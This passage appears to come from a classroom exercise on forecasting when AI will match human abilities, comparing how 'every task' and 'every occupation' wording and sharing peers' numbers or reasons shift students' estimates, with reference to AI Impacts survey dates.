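The teacher assigned the slips at random, so the 25-year gap comes from the wording or from chance. The class can then discuss whether a machine that does every task could fail to do an occupation. The exercise also tests one explanation for the similar gap in AI Impacts' surveys, where respondents, unlike these students, were asked about several difficult jobs before the question about occupations. If classes regularly found no gap, those earlier questions would become a more likely cause of the gap in the surveys, although students aren't AI researchers.

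Now suppose that both halves of the "every task" group started with the same median and spread, and then gave these second answers:

| What students saw | Students | New median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 9 | 2045 | 2040 to 2050 |
| Numbers and reasons | 9 | 2055 | 2045 to 2070 |

The estimates of students who saw only the numbers narrowed from a range of 25 years to 10, although nobody had given them an argument. Following the median can be sensible when the others know more, but these classmates were guessing too, so conformity is the more likely explanation.

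The students who also read the reasons moved their estimates ten years later and still disagreed as much as before. Conformity would have pulled their estimates towards 2045, so something in the reasons probably changed their minds. The class should then discuss which reasons did this. Students can check a claim such as "Robots improve more slowly than software", but "I thought the question was about when people will lose their jobs" corrects a misunderstanding without adding evidence about AI. With nine students in each half, one or two unusual answers could also produce the difference, so a teacher should combine results from several classes before drawing conclusions.

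The teacher should show the survey's own dates, 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, only at the end, since students who saw them earlier might copy them. The last question for the class is which group's second answers a journalist would be more likely to call a consensus. This is probably the group that saw only the numbers, even though its members had learned nothing new about AI.
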